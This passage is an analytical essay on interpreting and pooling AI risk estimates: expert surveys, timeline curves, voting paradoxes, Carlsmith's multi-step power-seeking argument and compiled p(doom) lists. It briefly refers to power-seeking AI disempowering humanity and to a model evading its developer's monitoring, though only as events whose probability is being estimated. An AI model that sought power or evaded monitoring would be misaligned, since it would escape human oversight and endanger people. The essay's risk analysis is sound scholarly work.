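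Another worry is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Grace replies that somebody whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The many answers of 10% or 50% would also be hard to interpret if people meant something far smaller. Another piece of evidence against this worry is that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. However, nobody has repeated the experiment with odds on AI researchers.

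### The 85% who did not reply

The survey reached about 18,500 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

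If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the published figures are too high. For example, if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up 31% of the profession, compared with 47% of the sample.

To avoid attracting mainly people interested in AI risk, Grace and colleagues described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 to anyone who completed the survey. About 95% of those who began it finished, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure.

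That comparison can't show what people like Dietterich would have said. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents for their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this reason is.

Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would be missing. She was partly right. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. People working in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so correcting for the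 lower response rate in Asia would raise the figures.

The median is fairly robust to small biases of this kind. Grace calculates that if the least concerned 5% had dropped out before the end, and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median of the full group would still have been 5%. A strong bias among the 85% who did not reply could still have moved it, and no analysis of the replies can rule that out.

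### From three answers to a date

Estimating when AI will reach some level of ability takes more steps than estimating a single probability:

1. Each respondent gives three points. Half of them say how many years it will take until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that it will happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve shows the probability that the event has happened by each year.
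3. For each year, they take the mean of everyone's probabilities. This produces one average curve, and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%.

This method gives machines a 50% chance of being able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and all *occupations* by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they answered the occupations question.

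The point at which AI had a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 17 years away among respondents asked to name years and 34 years away among those asked to name probabilities. Respondents were assigned a format at random, so the gap comes from how the question was asked, not from a disagreement between two kinds of expert. The published curve gives the two formats equal weight.

The second step distorts some individual answers. The researchers used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters, so they usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that match all three points hardly changes the average.

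The third step averages probabilities instead of years, which avoids an absurd result. Some people answered that AI would never be able to do all occupations, and the researchers recorded this as 100 million years. The mean number of years until a 50% chance that AI could do them all was therefore about 784,000. Three answers of "never" among about 390 respondents are enough to produce a mean of about that size. On the average curve, a person who says "never" counts as 0% in every year.

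The year 2047 is the midpoint of an average curve, not the middle respondent's answer, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it a "median estimate". Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks was 20 years, or 2043. Among those who named probabilities, the median probability reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063.

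### How an average curve can jump

When one person joins or leaves a survey, an average of probabilities normally changes little, but a date read from an average curve can change a lot. Suppose five assessors are sure that AI will take over all occupations between 2035 and 2045, and five are sure it will do so between 2150 and 2170. The average curve climbs to 50% by 2045 and stays there until 2150. If an eleventh assessor joins the early group, the curve crosses 50% in 2044, but if that assessor joins the late group, it crosses in 2152.

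The survey's curve for occupations is shallow, though never completely flat. In Adamczewski's recalculation it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116) and 80% only in 2843. Between 2051 and 2110 it rises by about half a point a year, so a shift of five points in average opinion would move the 50% date by roughly a decade. Past 2110 the same shift would move it much further. The shallow curve may partly explain why the published date for occupations fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, compared with 13 years for tasks.

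Adamczewski also looked at the individual probabilities behind the average. For occupations in 2040 and 2060, most people's curves are close to 0%, with a tail of higher values. For 2080 and 2100, they form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average curve is between 20% and 50% in those years, but it would be a mistake to read it as a moderate view that researchers share. For tasks, Adamczewski found skewed answers but no strong split in any year.

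The two clusters could appear even if researchers did not belong to two schools of thought. Suppose that people's expected dates are spread evenly from 2040 to 2160, and that each person is sure of their own date to within ten years. If they are asked about 2100, about 43% will give a probability below 5%, 43% will give one above 95%, and 15% will give one in between. People who are confident about widely different dates will look polarised when asked about any year near the middle of the range. An analyst who wants to know whether there are two camps should plot each person's 50% date instead.

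The shaded band around a published average curve is only a confidence interval for the mean. Grace and colleagues warn that their band is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because the respondents' forecasts had converged. Adamczewski shows that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### The case for 2073

Adamczewski made three main changes to the analysis. He treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight. He took the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean. He also showed the range of answers from the middle half of respondents.

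| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He calls the mean a reasonable option, but chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability in each year or the middle year for each probability. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because some curves are at 0% or 100% in nearly every year. If probabilities below about 10% are raised to that level and those above about 90% are lowered to that level, the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the ordinary mean.

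The median curve also looks more certain than the mean curve. It rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, while the mean curve takes 79 years for tasks and nearly 800 for occupations. The median curve is steep because the median jumps from the cluster near 0% to the one near 100% once more than half of the answers are in the higher cluster, not because researchers agree. A reader who mistakes that steepness for confidence among researchers is misled more badly than by the mean.

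Combining tasks and occupations raises a different objection. The gap between them comes from the wording, and 2073 lies between the two published dates but is not an answer to either question as asked. Adamczewski replies that people will quote a single date anyway. He checked 20 papers that cite the survey, and seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. His combined figure at least stops people from choosing whichever date they might prefer, but anyone who wants to understand the survey needs to know both dates and that they conflict.

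He is most confident about the third change, which is to show the range of responses. For 2048, the middle half of the respondents' probabilities ran from 1% to 60%, and for 2103, from 25% to 100%. A reader learns more from these ranges than from any of the nine dates in the table. Part of their width comes from the different wordings of the question, so they overstate how much people would disagree over a single, clearly worded one.

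### Naming the greatest worry

A survey by University College London seems to contradict the extinction figures. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science.

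The two results are compatible because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction by some distant date may still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would name extinction and the mean probability would be 10%. The open question measures priorities, which is useful to a government that wants to know what researchers think it should work on first, but not to someone who needs a probability for a calculation.

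Counting first choices also makes the result depend on how the analyst groups the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting 3,718 answers by hand. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk received 3.4%, but there were separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%).

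Together these five categories total as much as 12%, which would put them ahead of malicious use. The true total may be lower, because one answer could count in several categories, and some of the worries about control have nothing to do with extinction. Combining malicious use with the other kinds of misuse would put that group back in first place, with nearly 25%. Splitting similar answers into separate categories distorts the ranking, as vote splitting does in elections, so the safest conclusion is that no single worry dominated.

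The surveys' results are closer where their questions are more alike. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents could express concern about any number of scenarios, so these percentages are much higher than the shares in the University College London survey.

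Grace points out that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, and says that it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is defending a rival survey, but a low response rate is a fair concern. The 3% would not be an estimate of risk even if everyone had responded.

An older survey of language researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, used a third format, asking whether respondents agreed with a statement. In 2022, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could give either answer, depending on whether they consider 5% plausible, so the 64% can't be converted into a probability either.

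### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute surveys the same experts repeatedly, so changes in their forecasts reflect changes of mind and not a new sample.

One survey question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panellists had to forecast what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute that ran the survey reported the forecast share for rapid progress as the probability of that scenario. Critics objected that a forecast share is not a probability, and the institute revised its report.

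Suppose a panellist forecasts that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid". The panellist may be certain that progress will be a borderline case, which one expert in five will call rapid. The chance that a majority will choose "rapid" is then zero. Or the panellist may think there is a 20% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The chance of a majority is then 20%. It could even be nearly 40%, if a bare majority would choose "rapid" in some futures and nobody would in the rest. The 20% forecast is an average over possible futures and over the panellists in each, so it hides how much the panel will disagree when it looks back.

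Critics also pointed out that "best match" means only that the other two scenarios fit less well, not that everything in the chosen one has come true. They added that the slow scenario already included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which may have led people to expect faster progress than they would have forecast without seeing the scenario. These objections concern one of the report's 18 questions and don't affect the others.

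Another result from the panel shows how a description of quartiles can make readers picture two camps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* states that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter only 30%. These figures are almost certainly quartiles, meaning that a quarter gave 81% or more, a quarter gave 30% or less, and half gave something in between. That pattern fits a single broad group as well as it fits two camps.

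### More than half in favour of slowing or stopping

In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That figure combines people who want companies to take a little longer over each new model with people who want them to stop, which are very different positions. A government considering a halt needs to know how many researchers want one, and from the combined figure it can't tell whether the number is a handful, nearly all of the majority, or somewhere in between.

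The 2023 survey shows how much the grouping matters. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share | Share preferring this rate or a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 84.4% |
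| Much faster | 15.6% | 100% |

One journalist could correctly report from these answers that only 35% of respondents want slower progress, and another that 62% do not want it to speed up. The median answer is "current speed", and numbering the options from 1 to 5 gives a mean of 3.1, which is also closest to "current speed". But 73% of respondents preferred a different speed, so neither average shows that researchers are content with the current pace.

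Support for slowing down may well have risen in three years, given how much AI has advanced, but comparing 35% in 2023 with "more than half" in the November survey doesn't reliably measure the change. The 2023 question asked what speed would make people most optimistic, not what policy they favoured, and the answer options didn't mention stopping. Measuring the change would require the November survey's exact question, the count for each answer and the way it recruited respondents, all from the survey's own publication. Without these details, "more than half" supports the claim that many researchers want restraint, but not an estimate of how many have changed their minds.

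## Combining arguments that have several steps

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying probabilities. An analyst lists the things that would all have to happen before a catastrophe, estimates the probability of each one assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them. When several people work through the same list, averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying can give a very different answer from multiplying each person's estimates first and then averaging the results. Legal scholars encountered a simpler form of this problem in courts where several judges answer yes or no.

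### Three judges and a contract

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied cases like this one. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
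| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. The defendant has to pay if the court votes on the two premises and then applies the law, but not if it votes directly on liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the *discursive dilemma* and pointed out that it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. A safety panel could face it when deciding whether an AI model both could evade its developer's monitoring and would try to.

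In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no cleverer voting rule solves the problem. They considered groups of two or more people who judge at least two premises and a conclusion that depends on them, and asked for a rule with four properties:

- It works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own views are consistent.
- It counts everyone equally.
- Its verdict on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and the same votes lead to the same verdict whatever the statement is.
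- Its verdicts are complete and consistent, so the group takes a position on everything and never contradicts itself.

No rule has all four properties. If a rule counts the three judges equally and treats all statements alike, its verdict on a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept each of the statements "there was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "the defendant is not liable", so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and rejecting them means holding the defendant liable for breaking a contract that never existed.

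The same argument works for any larger group, because the group can be made up of trios like this one and pairs in which one person says yes to all three statements and the other says no to all three. The three statements still get equal numbers of votes. For a group of two, one such pair is enough.

### Ways out, and what they cost

*Premise-based* voting decides each premise by majority and derives the conclusion from the results. It doesn't treat all statements equally, because votes on the conclusion don't count. It also gives people a reason to misreport their views on the premises. Judge B, who thinks the defendant is not liable, can secure that result by also voting against the contract premise.

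In *conclusion-based* voting, members vote only on the outcome. This method does not satisfy completeness, because the group has no official view of the premises and so can't explain its decision.

A group can also leave questions open unless a large majority agrees. With two premises, requiring more than two-thirds of members to agree rules out contradictions like the judges', but with six premises the group needs more than six-sevenths. Alternatively, the group can let one member decide everything, but then members no longer have an equal say.

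The remaining option is to hope that the troublesome combinations of views don't occur. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of people can line up, perhaps from least to most worried, so that those who accept any given statement are all at one end. The person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, so the majority's views match that person's, which are consistent. The three judges can't line up this way.

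Whether a panel votes on the premises or the conclusion also affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose that three assessors judge whether a model could evade monitoring and whether it would try, and that each has an independent 70% chance of being right about each question. If the model both could and would, the panel detects the danger 61% of the time by voting on the premises and 49% by voting on the conclusion. If only one of the two is true, the panel raises a false alarm 17% of the time by voting on the premises and 11% by voting on the conclusion. A panel that fears missed dangers more than false alarms therefore has some reason to vote on the premises.

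### The same problem with probabilities

Probabilities don't remove the dilemma. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and ten people estimate both.

| First five say | Other five say | Their conclusions | Mean conclusion | Product of the mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 9% and 9% | 9% | 25% |
| 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 81% and 1% | 41% | 25% |

All ten people in the first row agree on 9%, while those in the second row are deeply split. The mean for each step is 50% in both rows, so multiplying the step averages gives 25% in both cases. Anyone who sees only those averages can't tell unanimous agreement from two opposing camps.

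The gap between the two methods has an exact size:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The *covariance* is positive when people who give a higher than average probability for one step tend to do the same for the other, and negative when they tend to give a lower than average probability for the other. Here it is −0.16 in the first row and +0.16 in the second. Other pooling rules have the same problem. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling the conclusions in the second row gives 17%, while pooling each step and multiplying the results gives 25%.

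An outsider who trusts the two halves equally, as rival accounts of which one is right, should average the conclusions. In the second row, the outsider gives the first step a 50% chance. If that step happens, the outsider's trust in the people who expected it should rise from 50% to 90%. The probability of the second step, given the first, is then

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%,

and 50% × 82% is 41%. The same calculation gives 9% in the first row. Multiplying average steps goes wrong here because it keeps the weights equal after the first step has shown who was probably right.

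The 25% is correct if we instead assume that being right about one step is no sign of being right about the other. This could be true if the steps belong to different fields. Suppose the first five people in the top row are engineers, who understand only the first step, and the other five are political scientists, who understand only the second. An outsider should then take the 90% that each profession gives for the step it understands, and conclude 81%. All ten people said 9%, but they would have agreed by coincidence, because each profession was wrong about the step it doesn't understand.

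### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known multi-step estimate of AI risk comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked a group of them to estimate the same steps. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares their final medians, from May 2023, with his original figures. Each estimate is the probability that a step happens by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

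| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
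| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the steps** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Published conclusion** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters' median estimate for the conclusion is about five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. This can happen without anyone making an arithmetic mistake, because the median for each step can come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product.

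The steps still show that the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what happens after companies deploy dangerous systems, which their conclusions of 1% and 5% don't show. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, where their probabilities multiply to 42% and his to 21%. On the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Carlsmith also thinks the last step is largely a question of ethics, not forecasting. A reader who considers permanent disempowerment catastrophic by definition can drop that step and get 0.5% from the pooled steps instead of 0.2%.

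The individual forecasts show how much the order of operations matters. In September 2022, before they discussed the questions, 21 superforecasters answered alone, and 20 gave a number for every step. Their answers combine as follows:

| Rule | Combine each step, then multiply | Multiply each person's steps, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities first, then combining the results, raises the mean and lowers the median. The mean rises because two forecasters gave fairly high estimates at almost every step, and their products, 16% and 8%, make up four-fifths of the sum of all 20. The median falls because 14 of the 20 gave at least one step a probability of 10% or less, though not all the same step. The few who most doubt a given step have little effect on its median, but a single low probability makes a person's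 product small.

The forecasters also stated overall probabilities, with a median of 0.3%. Most of these were close to the product of the forecaster's own steps, but one forecaster stated 5% although their steps multiply to 0.007%, and another stated 15% although theirs multiply to 0.4%. In this first round, pooling the steps gave a higher figure than pooling the overall probabilities. In the final round, after discussion and with additional forecasters, it gave a lower one. Neither method, therefore, reliably produces the higher estimate of risk.

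### When the list of steps biases everyone

Good Judgment also asked the forecasters about the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who estimate a long chain of steps may judge the later steps without imagining that the earlier ones have happened, or may hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Both habits make the combined probability too low. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't give six steps together more than 26%. If the list instead named six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same person could give survival no more than 26%, which makes the risk at least 74%.

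Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, preferred to treat survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. Soares grouped the argument into three steps, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and arrived at about 77% overall. If a list of steps biases everyone who answers it, no method of pooling their answers can correct that bias. Asking separately for the overall probability, as Good Judgment did, at least shows whether people accept the probability implied by their answers to the steps.

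The superforecasters' other answers offer a partial check on the 1% figure. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. This doesn't contradict the 1%, because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe, but a reader could easily quote either figure as the superforecasters' estimate of the risk.

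### How 18.7% became 1.6%

These choices can change the headline estimate substantially. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15%, assuming that AGI is built, and counted a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change. Bates argued for 1.6% in a contest essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Bates pooled the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds and multiplied the results, which gave 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the pooled answer was 23.2%.

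He then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, so a single run could combine different people's views. About half the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

Bates took this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. He explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise. Bates argues that AI risk is similar. If one step in the argument is very unlikely, the product of the probabilities is low even when the other steps are likely, so low estimates affect the product more than high ones do.

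Commenters objected that he should have used the arithmetic mean. An average of probabilities is itself a probability, as in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example of the two urns, whereas the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. One commenter pointed out that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the runs, and that those runs alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

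The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was about 9.7%, which would not have counted as a major change for the Future Fund. Bates replied that he weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, that both choices were defensible, and that his main point was the spread of the results. He argued that a funder should plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk world rather than for the average of the two.

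The objection is right for anyone who reads the simulation as Bates does. He describes the runs as worlds we might live in, and says the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% in ours. An outsider who accepts that description has to average the risk over those worlds, as they would over any set of rival accounts. The geometric mean of odds would be easier to defend if the runs were noisy judgements of a single risk instead of different worlds.

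Even the claim about low-risk worlds is doubtful, because the simulation shows how people's answers vary, not how the risk itself varies. The survey doesn't distinguish between respondents who think the outcome is a matter of chance and those who are unsure whether the world is safe or dangerous.

### Shuffling the respondents

The simulation also picks each step's estimate from a random person, which assumes that someone's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the next. Bates accepted this as the strongest argument against the simulation. A commenter imagined Aida, who gives all six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives them all 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, with a mean of 47%. If a simulation shuffles their answers, most runs contain several of Aida's low figures, and the mean falls to 2.6%.

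In reply to questions, Bates recalculated his results without shuffling. The same questionnaires therefore support all of these figures:

| What is combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, before multiplying | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Products of shuffled answers | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Products of each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Conclusions stated directly | not reported | 23.2% |

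The first two means are equal because, when the steps are independent, the mean of the products is the product of the means. The 5,000 runs were not needed to find this mean. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, because people who were worried about one step tended to be worried about others. Bates found more correlation between the steps than chance would produce, but thought it too weak to overturn his conclusion, given how uncertain the estimates were.

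The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean of odds after multiplying instead of before, so it doesn't show that uncertainty makes AI safer. The result also depends heavily on a few respondents. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, the figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The last column of the table also shows how pooling can hide inconsistent answers. Bates considered the answers consistent because the product of the pooled steps (18.7%) roughly matched the pooled conclusions (23.2%). But multiplying each respondent's steps first and then pooling the products gives only 2.3%, a tenth of their pooled conclusions. Some respondents must have stated conclusions far above what their steps implied, and pooling each step first hid this.

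The steps helped locate a disagreement. Bates found that the self-described experts were close to the whole group on most questions but much more pessimistic about whether humanity could contain a misbehaving AGI. They gave a 76% chance that it would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57% for all respondents.

### Two scores that belong together

Panels of AI systems can make the same mistake as panels of people. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested ways of judging 378 actions from nine games refereed by AI systems. For each action, a judge sets a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if a 20-sided die roll plus the modifier equals or exceeds the difficulty. One method used a panel of four AI models from different developers.

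The first version of the panel took the median difficulty and, separately, the median modifier. For one action the four judges answered as follows:

| Judge | Difficulty | Modifier | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | +3 | 50% |
| Second | 11 | +3 | 65% |
| Third | 17 | +9 | 65% |
| Fourth | 12 | +6 | 75% |

The difficulties range widely, from 11 to 17, but the second and third judges, who are furthest apart on difficulty, agree exactly about the chance of success. Taking the medians of difficulty and modifier separately gives 13 and 4.5, a pair that no judge gave, and implies a 60% chance. The median of the four judges' chances of success is 65%.

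Epstein therefore changed the rule. The panel now converts each judge's two scores into one probability, takes the median, and converts the median back into a difficulty. The two rules gave different difficulties for 307 of the 378 rulings, by about two points on average and by up to seven. A two-point difference typically changes the result for two of the die's 20 faces, so many rolls would have the same result under either rule.

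In this example, it is clearly right to combine the conclusions, because a difficulty means nothing without its modifier. The steps of an argument about AI can depend on each other in a similar way. A forecaster who expects developers to catch dangerous behaviour in time might assign a low probability either to safe systems being much harder to build or to deployed systems doing great harm. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters gave these two steps 100% and 0.001%, and another gave them 5% and 60%. If people express the same doubt at different steps, the average for each step mixes answers to different questions.

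### What to ask each person for

Survey organisers should ask each respondent for a probability for every step and an overall probability, then show them the product of their step probabilities before they submit. Someone who sees 0.4% beside their overall estimate of 15% can correct a step, revise that estimate, or explain which route to catastrophe the steps leave out.

Combining conclusions is the better default for the published figure. It keeps each person's reasoning intact and suits an outsider who thinks the respondents hold rival accounts. Combining steps is better when different people are competent to judge different steps, but the organisers should then decide in advance whose answers count for which step.

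The step averages are also worth publishing as a guide to where people disagree, but readers should not multiply them. If two steps both average 50%, the mean of the respondents' own conclusions could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. To narrow this range, a reader needs each person's answers on a single row of the data, with names removed.

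## Judging a collection of p(doom) figures

Survey respondents are all asked the same questions, but people who give p(doom) figures in interviews and on social media each answer whatever question they have in mind. Shendruk prints a typical short list, with Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, at above 0%, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, at 10–25%, and Elon Musk at 10–30%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is at above 80%, and the author Eliezer Yudkowsky is at above 95%. The mean is 42.5% if we use the midpoint of each range and the stated limit where there is only one, but nobody on the list gave a figure between 30% and 80%.

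### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), and wrote that its builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low, but wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

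Coxon's post gives a period ending around 2030 and no probability, while the period in Hubinger's post ends in 2036. Shendruk mistakenly gives 2030 as the date for Hubinger's figure, possibly from confusing the two posts.

News coverage also left out details. McGreevy's (2026) headline for *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept both the "over" and the decade. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omitted the decade. Maxwell's headline rounded the figure to 10%, and the article's first sentence changed the timeframe to "the future" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. Someone compiling a list from these reports could record the same sentence in three different ways.

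On 10 September Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but people could lose control of AI without dying out, and "meaningful risk" does not specify a probability. In 2023 Christiano had given separate figures of about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Anyone compiling a list with a single p(doom) column would have to choose between these two figures.

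### One list, entry by entry

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* is unusually careful because it records what each person was estimating. The 2023 page contains 25 estimates by 15 people who had published on AI safety. The table shows the estimate that AI Impacts marked as each person's latest.

| Person and year | What the figure refers to | By when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace, 2023 | Bad future because AI agents with bad goals control mental work | not stated | 19% |
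| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI that can plan strategically | 2070 | over 10% |
| Nate Soares, 2021 | The same | 2070 | 77% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | Artificial general intelligence kills everyone | not stated | about 100% |
| Paul Christiano, 2019 | How much worse the future is, on average, because people fail to align AI | not stated | 10% |
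| Peter Wildeford, 2023 | Existential risk, in several scenarios | not stated | 22% |
| Adam Gleave, 2019 | AI causes a significant risk of harm, given a middling safety effort | not stated | 30–40% |
| Rohin Shah, 2020 | Existential risk from AI | not stated | 5% |
| James Fodor, 2020 | Unaligned AI permanently dominates humanity | not stated | 0.05% |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2023 | AI coup | not stated | 25% |
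| Stuart Armstrong, 2020 | AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently limit its potential | not stated | 5–30% |
| Eli Lifland, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over | 2100 | 35% |
| Andrew Critch, 2023 | Humanity does not survive | 2073 | 80% |
| Scott Aaronson, 2023 | The race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction | not stated | 2% |

The mean of the last column is about 30% and the median is 19%, but neither is the probability of any particular event. Only five of the fifteen entries have a deadline. Only Carlsmith and Soares estimated the same event by the same date, and Soares's figure is more than seven times Carlsmith's lower limit. Christiano's 10% is an expected loss rather than a probability, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or the certainty of losing a tenth. Critch's entry, as worded, covers the end of humanity from any cause.

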